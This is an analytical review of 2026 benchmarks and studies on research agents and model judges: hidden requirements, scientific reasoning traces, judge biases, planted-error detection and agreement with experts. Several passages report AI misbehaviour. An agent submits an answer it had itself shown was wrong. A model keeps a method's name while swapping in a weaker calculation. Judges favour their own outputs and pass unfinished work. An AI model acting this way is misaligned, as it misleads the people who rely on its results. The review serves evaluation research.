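Researchers usually ask an agent for one step in a project that already has half-finished files, failed attempts and earlier decisions, and rarely for a whole paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), released in November, contains 75 such requests from researchers' own sessions with agents. The agent being tested receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were when the researcher made the request, without any cleanup.

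A model judge, GLM-5.3, checks the work against about 16 yes-or-no requirements per task, and the agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. Some requirements are explicit in the request. The others are not listed for the agent, but a competent researcher should infer them from the project. Before the release, each task's author reviewed every requirement that a trial run had failed and revised the task if the failure was unfair.

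One task asks the agent to repair a program that learns to match photographs with three-dimensional scans. In two of the attempts, the agent got training to work again, so a grader that checked only for that would have passed both. One attempt met all 20 requirements, but the other met only 16 because the agent had changed how the program compares positions and calculates its errors, departing from the method in the project's reference paper.

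Lin and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure matters by grading the same work twice. The first grading covered only the explicit requests and general professional standards. The second added requirements from the project's history, materials and files.

| Model | General checks only | With project requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
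| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Scores were bound to fall somewhat, since every extra requirement gives an agent another chance to fail. Three models with nearly identical scores on general checks ended up 11.6 points apart, which is more informative than the fall itself. Lin and colleagues chose these three because their first scores were so close, so the table does not show whether project requirements would separate other models as clearly.

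On the full list, GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. These models are much newer than those in ResearchArena, and they usually come close to passing. GPT-6.1-Sol met an average of 92.7% of the requirements in each task, and most of its failed attempts missed only one or two. But one missed requirement can invalidate an experiment. In one repair, DeepSeek's model kept the name of a component from the original method but replaced the component itself with a simpler calculation that could not do the same job.

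The models had the most trouble designing and executing experiments, with average pass rates of 59% and 57%, compared with 86% for preparing data and software. Lin and colleagues suggest that a failed installation produces an error message, whereas a badly designed experiment can run without errors and still not answer the question.

These pass rates are sensitive to the judge because a single wrong "fail" on a requirement fails the whole task. When two other models graded the same work on some of the tasks, they agreed on 93% of requirements, with a kappa of 0.72, but one marked 18% of the requirements as failed and the other 12%. The ranking of the tested models changed little, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent's work is fully correct. Lin and colleagues have no independent human verdicts to show which judge was more accurate.

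### Does evidence change the agent's mind?

Files can show what an agent did, but not whether it took its results seriously. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studies this by examining agents' reasoning in traces from eight kinds of scientific task. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown molecule from measurements.

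Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each trace into a diagram. It first labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. It then drew links between steps, such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this evidence contradicts it", and supported each link with a quotation from the trace. Software searched the diagrams for predefined patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to a test, which counts as untested.

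| Pattern, as a share of traces | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

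In one trace, for example, the agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right answer, then ignored the list and guessed. In another, it simulated the measurements its proposed molecule would produce and found that they didn't match the real ones. It wrote that its proposal could not be right, but later dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the same molecule.

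Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically. The examples support this, but the percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. Every tool output counts as evidence, including routine output that even a careful researcher might have no reason to use again. This could explain why unused evidence was more common in tasks with a known procedure (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%). It may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, had the highest rate of unused evidence, since it made more tool calls and so had more outputs to leave unused.

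The coding model also had instructions to omit a link when it was unsure. This helps avoid invented links, but many of the bad patterns consist of a missing link, so these omissions make the agents look worse. The model read the traces in sections of 20 messages, so it could also have missed evidence that an agent used much later.

Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links. They were checking what the model had produced, so the figure is less informative about links it missed. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.07. They accepted nearly all the labels and links but had little agreement about which few were wrong.

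The figures for revising hypotheses are somewhat more convincing than those for unused evidence, because routine outputs can't inflate them. But an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it, and an agent may change its mind without recording it in the trace. The study also doesn't compare the agents with human scientists, whose notes would contain some unused measurements and untested hunches too.

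## What sways model judges and what they miss

A model judge can go wrong when something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, changes its verdict, or when a real fault doesn't. Researchers have mostly studied irrelevant influences by having judges grade short answers, where they can alter one feature and keep the rest the same. They have fewer results for long reports and agent traces, which take much longer to check.

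### Position

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. To measure it, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. An unbiased judge chooses each position half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the chat comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' original study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, favoured one position about 69% of the time.

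Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most consistent judges when given the same prompt again. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict each time, so a developer can't detect this bias by running a comparison twice in the same order.

On short answers, the newest judges have nearly lost their position bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 comparisons and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when a judge saw the same prompt again. The swap changed an extra 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models, but at most 6 for each of five models from 2026.

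Long texts are harder to judge consistently. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) swapped the order within pairs of medical reviews that averaged nearly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 55.6% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in 23.3%. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself in 50%. These judges are older than the ones that did well on short answers, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

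The usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. On the medical reviews, more than half of GPT-5.2's verdicts would become ties. These ties may do little harm to a ranking of agents. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts often fall on the comparisons that matter least for a ranking. Ties are a bigger problem for someone who needs to know which of two particular reports is better.

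### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what they contain. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation can't fully separate length from quality. Padding an existing answer is a cleaner test.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the bias toward padded answers had reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, while all five judges from 2026 marked it down. When the better answer was padded, each of the five turned against it in over 5 more comparisons per 100 than chance would explain. The prompt had told them to ignore length, which is the usual remedy, so that instruction isn't enough. The unpadded answer in these comparisons was the less clear one, though a reader might also prefer an answer without padding.

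The evidence that model judges favor research reports simply for being longer is weak. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, found almost no correlation between word count and judge score across 800 reports, and little association within most of its 50 tasks. Length can still outweigh content for some judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) describe another team's experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

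### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's work more than the work deserves. It is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be the best one. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. They compared each answer's rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

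All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. If the other judges put an answer fourth, for example, the model that wrote it would typically put it slightly above third. A small part of this gap arises because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the remaining answers down. If all eight models share the same bias, the bias accounts for about 1.07 places and this displacement for the other 0.15.

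The bias appeared even though the answers had no names on them, so hiding names leaves most of it in place. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. One plausible cause is that a model relies on the same beliefs when writing and grading. If it mistakes Study C for a study of exam marks when writing a report, it may make the same mistake when grading one.

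Precise criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas, to identify wrong verdicts. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the output was their own. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly. On a medical chat benchmark whose criteria require more judgement, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

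Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote among five judges from different model families, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Panels help less than their size suggests if their members make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between votes of 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models and above 0.94 in panels of small Qwen models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

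Self-preference matters especially when a company uses its own model to measure how much that model contributes. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A steady bias would probably not explain such a steep rise, but it could make the 26% too high. The figures from the studies above can't correct the estimate, because those studies measured how models rate the quality of answers, not how they judge who led a piece of work. Having people or another company's model rate a sample of the same work would be a better check.

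### Fluency and tone

Fluency bias is a preference for polished writing over better substance. Clear writing is part of a report's quality, so it is hard to say how much credit for it is too much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites evidence that judges confuse fluency with other qualities, such as relevance, even when the prompt asks about them separately. Researchers add to the confusion by defining fluency inconsistently. Of three papers the study compared, all of which tested judges on the same summarization benchmark, one used the benchmark's definition, one used its own and one gave none.

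Tests that change only an answer's tone separate style from content more cleanly. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Lukassen et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 judged pairs of answers without a reasoning step and kept only 9% of its original verdicts after one answer in each pair was rewritten in an angry tone. Claude Opus 5.5 kept 43% after similar rewrites in a sad tone. These figures cover only rewrites that two models compared with the originals and judged unchanged in substance. Lukassen and colleagues also found that judges from 2026 were no less sensitive to emotional tone than those from 2024.

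These percentages show that wording alone can reverse a verdict, but not how often this happens on research benchmarks, where reports are rarely angry or sad. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges can also change correct verdicts in response to unsupported assertions, so the text an agent submits can sway its grader.

A common remedy for fluency bias is to score substance separately from style. Another is to show the judge expert-graded examples, an approach tested in a study of literature reviews.

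### When the judge prefers the machine's draft

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 experts compared pairs of literature reviews, some written by people and the rest by nine AI systems, without knowing who or what had written each one. They chose the better draft on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness, and ranked the human drafts first on all five. AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human ones.

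Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of these comparisons to a model judge, Qwen3-235B. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely its ranking of the systems matched the experts'. Agreement was moderate on coverage, with a rho of 0.552, and lower on the other qualities, at 0.430 to 0.467.

The ratings for overall usefulness show what went wrong. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a competitor with a 400-point lead should win about ten of eleven comparisons.

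| Writer | Rating from experts | Rating from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts' ratings put a human draft's chance of beating one by GPT-5.2 at about 78%, while the model judge's ratings put it near zero.

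Nearly all of this disagreement concerns the human drafts. Without them, the judge and the experts rank the nine AI systems in almost the same order (rho = 0.97), except that the judge places Qwen Deep Research and Qwen3 235B one place higher each. This could be self-preference, since the judge is also a Qwen model, but two swaps could easily be chance. A judge like this could be useful for comparing AI systems but not for deciding whether any of them writes as well as a person.

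The judge's advantage on coverage is less certain. The published ratings give a rho of 0.50 for coverage and 0.64 for overall usefulness, which reverses the reported order. The reported values may differ because they come from the sample of 500 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge mistakes fluent, model-like writing for quality. This is plausible, but the drafts may also differ in ways that the comparison can't separate from fluency, such as format. The extreme result also comes mainly from one judge. On overall usefulness, GPT-5.4 had a rho of 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.809, though GPT-5.4's rho was only 0.370 on whether citations supported the claims.

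To improve the judge, Zhao and colleagues added examples to its prompt. Some were comparisons that experts had decided, chosen for a similar topic or structure. Others were research suggestions from the human drafts. On overall usefulness, the examples raised Qwen's rho from 0.467 to 0.792 and GPT-5.4's to 0.952. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's only to 0.634. But most of the original error came from underrating human drafts, so the examples may have taught the judge to favour writing that resembles those drafts. This would correct the ranking even if the judge had become no better at recognizing a good synthesis.

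### Long reports that miss the question

LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, compares model judges with experts on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long analyses. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of judges. Across 32 combinations of judge and prompt, accuracy averaged 56.4%. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference to compare against, reached 67.4%.

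Chen and colleagues describe the average as only slightly above the 50% expected from random choices. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a judge that calls a tie is marked wrong unless the experts also called one, and the benchmark counts refusals and prompts too long for the model as errors. Still, even in the best result, about a third of the verdicts are wrong.

Giving model judges a rubric or a reference answer helped most when it matched the task. On 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench, a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On analyses with a right or wrong final answer, a reference answer raised it from 55% to 82%. But rubrics made judges less accurate when grading the content of surveys and when grading medical reviews, and combining a rubric with a reference was slightly worse overall than using the reference alone.

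Two cases show how a long report can mislead a judge. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered software commands and other general topics, but had only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the second, a user asked how a particular communication method from Anthropic works, and the report mostly described a different method with a similar purpose. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

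Two selected cases show how a judge can overrate a long report without generally preferring longer ones, but they can't show how common this is. Accuracy fell as texts grew longer in three of the benchmark's six datasets but not in the others, so the difficulty also seems to depend on the task.

### Leniency

Both of those reports scored far too high. Leniency is a general tendency to pass work that should fail. Two rates describe it: the hit rate, which is the share of sound work a judge passes, and the false-pass rate, which is the share of faulty work it passes. A good judge has a high hit rate and a low false-pass rate.

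*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 model judges on feedback that models had written for 366 faulty student programs. People had already marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

A judge can miss most of the invalid feedback and still have high overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a judge passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces, 75 of them invalid, it correctly passes 888 and rejects about 19. Its accuracy is therefore 91%, even though it misses 56 of the 75 invalid pieces.

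The standard remedy, a majority vote, caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any piece that at least four of the 14 judges considered invalid, they caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but rejected about one valid piece in six.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is very different from research. But newer judges make a similar mistake when grading agents. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recorded runs in which agents operated a computer. Two-thirds of the judges' combined errors were accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge. A few judges, including GPT-5.2, were stricter, but they also rejected more successful runs. Such differences in strictness may help explain why *MiroEval*'s scores rose so much when Gemini models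 replaced GPT models as graders.

### Planting one error at a time

Measuring what a judge misses in research requires knowing what is wrong with the work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, introduces the REFLECT benchmark, which uses deliberately planted errors. These errors fall into 17 types in three groups.

| Where the error is | Pairs | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
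| Reasoning | 140 | Repeating searches without progress, shallow reflection, leaving out evidence, inventing evidence |
| Tool use | 132 | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition from a request, entering a wrong value, getting irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, adding a fact that no source contains |
| Report | 200 | Incomplete coverage, drifting off topic, bad citations, claims without evidence, fabrication, poor writing, incoherence |

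The researchers began with runs and reports from strong agents. They checked that each planned error wasn't already present at the chosen place, then had a model rewrite only that step of the run or passage of the report to introduce it. In the run on school start times, for example, the model might remove "teenagers" from a search request, so that the agent appears to search for studies of pupils of any age.

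Software discarded pairs with no real change or with formatting problems. Two annotators with graduate-level training then confirmed that the new version contained the planted error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86). This left 472 pairs, each with an original and a version containing the planted error. The originals may have other faults, but both versions share them, so they shouldn't affect the comparison.

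In the main test, 14 judges scored each version separately, averaging their marks for several qualities. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the sound version a higher score. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
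| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, and no judge led in all three. Judges were best at noticing that an agent had chosen the wrong tool, and GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs with that error. But its success rate was only 37.0% when a step cited the wrong source or added an unsupported fact, which are among the errors that matter most in research. The best judge reached 51.9% on those pairs.

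The judges in REFLECT date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may do better. But newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, beat several newer and more capable models on reasoning errors. A good result on one test also may not carry over to another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on chat comparisons and twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers.

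### How to read the detection rates

Ties count as misses, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A judge that gave both items in every pair the same mark would score 0%. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning errors probably comes mostly from ties.

Suppose two judges each succeed on 46 of 100 pairs. On the other 54, the first judge gives both versions the same mark, while the second gives the flawed version a higher one. The first judge misses many errors but is right whenever it marks the two versions differently. The second does no better than chance. A developer who sees only the 46% accuracy can't tell which kind of judge they have.

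Some ties may be reasonable. When a judge marks a whole run on four qualities from 1 to 5, the average can take only 17 values. One small error in a long run may also not justify a lower mark. It would help to know how experts score the same pairs. The kappa of 0.86 doesn't show this, because the annotators knew which error to look for and saw the two versions side by side with the changes highlighted. They agreed that the errors were there, which is much easier than noticing them unprompted.

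Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. If an agent had dropped "teenagers" from its search, it would have read different studies, and the mistake would have affected its later steps. In a planted version, the later steps still follow from the original search. That mismatch could make the error easier to notice, or the lack of consequences could make it easier to overlook. The researchers did check that their error types occur in natural runs. Wang and colleagues' test on natural errors, in which GPT-5.4 found at most about a third of the faulty stretches, also suggests that judges miss many errors. But the judge had to locate each error in that test, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

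### Judging in small pieces

Judges did much better when they scored one step or passage at a time. For a reasoning error, the judge read the run as far as the edited step and scored only that step. The table compares this with scoring the whole run or report, either with separate marks for several qualities (a rubric) or with one overall score.

| Judge and method | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole | Report: one passage |
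|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, one score | 22.9% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubric | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one score | 25.0% | 55.7% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, rubric | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, one score | 0.0% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning errors with the rubric. A single bad step has little effect on the score for a long run, but a large effect when the judge scores only that step.

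This test is easier than grading in practice, because the benchmark has already selected the step that contains the error. A developer grading a real run wouldn't know where to look and would have to score every step, which would cost more. In a run of 30 steps, the judge would have about 29 chances to mark down a sound step, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

Some faults are harder to see when a judge looks at one part at a time. Judging the whole run was better at catching shallow reflection, where an agent summarizes what it has found without noticing what is missing. Judging the whole report was better at catching drift off topic. In the school example, a paragraph about how sleep affects memory might be accurate and well written, but only a judge that reads the rest of the report would notice that this topic had replaced the question about exam marks. Judging both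 the parts and the whole would cover more types of error than either alone.

Rubrics consistently helped with reports. They raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on single passages from 23.2% to 56.9%. The researchers say this is because faults in a report correspond fairly well to the qualities in a rubric, such as relevance and factual accuracy. Some of the gain may also come from averaging several marks, which allows more possible scores than one overall mark and so should produce fewer ties.

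The rubric had mixed results for reasoning errors. It helped GPT-5.4 judge whole runs but made almost no difference when the model judged single steps, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's success on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. Marking several qualities across a long trace is harder than giving one overall score, and weaker judges may not do it reliably. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before scoring likewise mainly helped stronger judges with reports.

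### Picking the best of several runs

Some developers run an agent several times on the same question and keep the version that a judge scores highest. REFLECT imitates this by grouping each sound version with four to seven flawed ones. The judge succeeds only if the sound version outscores all of them. Accuracy was lower than in the one-to-one comparisons and fell most for the research process, where the judge had to compare several long traces.

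Each flawed candidate added gives the judge another chance to overlook an error. If a judge has a 50% chance of scoring the sound version above each of five flawed ones, the chance that it scores the sound version above all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because all five use the same score for the sound version, so the real drop should be smaller. Generating extra runs may therefore give a developer better candidates while making the judge less likely to choose the best one.

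## Whether agreement with experts can vouch for a judge

Benchmark developers usually defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Du and colleagues report that RACE, DeepResearch Bench's report-quality score, agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. They conclude that RACE grades reports reliably and accurately. But the experts may be wrong, and both figures depend on which reports the developers compare and how they count ties.

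### Five experts and 600 comparisons

In a March 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined this kind of evidence in detail. They used their institute's own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, which has 200 real computer science questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each report on how many of the necessary points it covers, how many of its paragraphs address the question, citation precision and citation recall. A report's score is the average of the four marks.

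The researchers hired five annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Four had PhD-level training and one had a master's degree. For each question, an annotator read reports from three of six systems and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each ranking contains three pairs, so 200 questions gave 600 pairwise comparisons, and two annotators judged each one. To turn the judge's scores into verdicts, the researchers treated small differences as ties and set the threshold so that the judge and the experts had about the same share of ties.

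The two experts agreed with each other in 55.0% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with an expert in 51.6%, so by this measure the judge seems almost as good as a second expert. Graders who picked "first", "second" and "tie" at random, each equally often, would agree a third of the time. When both experts agreed, which left less doubt about what an expert would prefer, the judge still matched them only 62.4% of the time. A third expert would have missed some of those verdicts too, but the study had only two experts per comparison, so it couldn't measure how many.

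The experts' agreement of 55.0% is low partly because the researchers counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. They say that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% of cases would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts chose opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons. Much of their disagreement would then be about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

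### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Averaged over all the questions, the experts and the judge ranked the six systems as follows.

| System | Rank from experts | Rank from judge |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's research agent | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller model trained on answers from the institute's system | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

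The reported system-level Kendall's tau is 0.40. The rankings in the table disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems, which gives a slightly higher tau of (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47. A random ranking would match the experts at least that well about one time in seven. On individual reports, tau was only 0.25.

Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Without it, the reported system-level tau rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the comparisons where both experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect the cause was their formatting. They had converted every report to one layout so that style would not identify the system, and this may have damaged Elicit's reports most. Their explanation is plausible, but they looked into Elicit because the judge and the experts disagreed about it, and removing the worst disagreement from any comparison raises the agreement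 that remains. The judge may also have failed to notice that the reports were confusing.

A poor judge can still have a high system-level correlation with experts. On DeepResearch Bench, RACE's average scores for four agents correlated at 0.995 with the experts' average scores. When Du and colleagues replaced RACE with a plain prompt, the correlation was still 0.989, although the prompt matched the experts on only 58.9% of individual pairs. Four agents of clearly different quality are easy to rank, so the statistic hardly distinguishes a careful method from a crude one. Within single tasks, the correlations averaged 0.60 for RACE and 0.40 for the plain prompt. These averages exclude 13 of the 50 tasks, which the researchers removed because the experts' scores were too inconsistent. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a similar case from research on conversational systems, in which the system-level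 correlation was perfect but agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

Averaging over many comparisons doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, because it doesn't correct a judge that consistently favours the wrong system. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges grade 4,000 chat comparisons on which users had already voted. All five agreed poorly with individual votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Their rankings of the nine chat systems matched the voters' ranking to very different degrees, from hardly at all (a tau of 0.17, for GPT-6 Luna) to very closely (0.89, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

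### The choice of systems changes the result

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for different subsets of the six systems, using the experts' ranking to decide which were strong and which were weak.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two strongest | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three strongest | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
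| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge therefore agrees with the same experts 43% or 84% of the time, depending on which reports they compare. It also appears to do better than a second expert when the systems differ widely, and much worse than one when the systems are close. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly warns that, for search engines, a larger and more varied set of systems raises the correlation between a judge's ranking and people's, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

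Developers mostly want to compare strong systems, which is what the judge did worst at. In DeepResearch Bench, two agents scored well above the other two, so some of its 71.3% agreement probably comes from easy comparisons. The number of people and questions also matters, and the human study for *MiroEval* had only five of each.

### Specialists and near-specialists

In the main study, the experts graded whatever questions they received. The researchers added two smaller settings to test whether knowing the subject better made a difference. In the near-expert setting, four annotators each graded five questions in or near their own fields, giving 60 pairs. In the deep-expert setting, all five annotators each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. They ranked the reports and also scored them on the same qualities the judge used.

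| What the researchers compared | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score and expert's ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Judge's coverage mark and expert's ranking | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Judge's coverage mark and expert's coverage mark | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Judge's relevance mark and expert's relevance mark | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Judge's citation recall and expert's citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

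The second and third rows show why overall preference is a poor test of a specific mark. The coverage mark looks worthless when compared with the experts' rankings, but moderately good when compared with the experts' own marks for coverage. The results can differ because an expert can like a report least even if it covers everything.

Agreement was higher again when people and the judge checked exactly the same text. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked the citations of 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Other tests of judges have found the same leniency, which an agreement percentage alone doesn't show.

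Hwang and colleagues conclude from the first row that the judge can stand in for a knowledgeable general researcher but not for a specialist. But the judge matched the near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and the deep experts on 43 of 75, and samples this small often differ by 8 points through chance. The deep-expert setting also had an extra annotator, new questions and another product in place of Elicit. The judge's relevance marks showed the opposite pattern and were closer to the deep experts' than to the near-experts'.

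A further experiment suggests that some of the disagreement is over answers the experts do not hold firmly. They reviewed 151 cases in which the judge had marked the relevance of a passage differently from them, often with the judge's reasons in front of them. In both settings, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to change to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. When several answers are acceptable, comparing a judge with only one of them can mislead developers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the usual checks could lead developers to choose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they would have chosen by allowing for multiple acceptable answers.

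If the gap between near-experts and specialists is real, it matters most for research at the frontier of a field. A specialist may know that a widely cited method fails under certain conditions, or that someone published a supposedly new idea years ago. Few people can check such things, so benchmarks mostly recruit near-experts, and agreeing with them doesn't show that a judge can catch these problems. But the study can't show that the judge is worse than a second specialist, because only one specialist graded each question. Its annotators also had quite different priorities. One person's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, and another's followed citation recall and relevance. Because there were only five annotators, choosing different ones could have changed the results.

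### Six judges with similar results

The researchers repeated the main comparison with six judge configurations: a fresh run of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. Agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, and the system-level tau from 0.40 to 0.53. The low agreement was therefore not specific to one model, at least among models from 2025.

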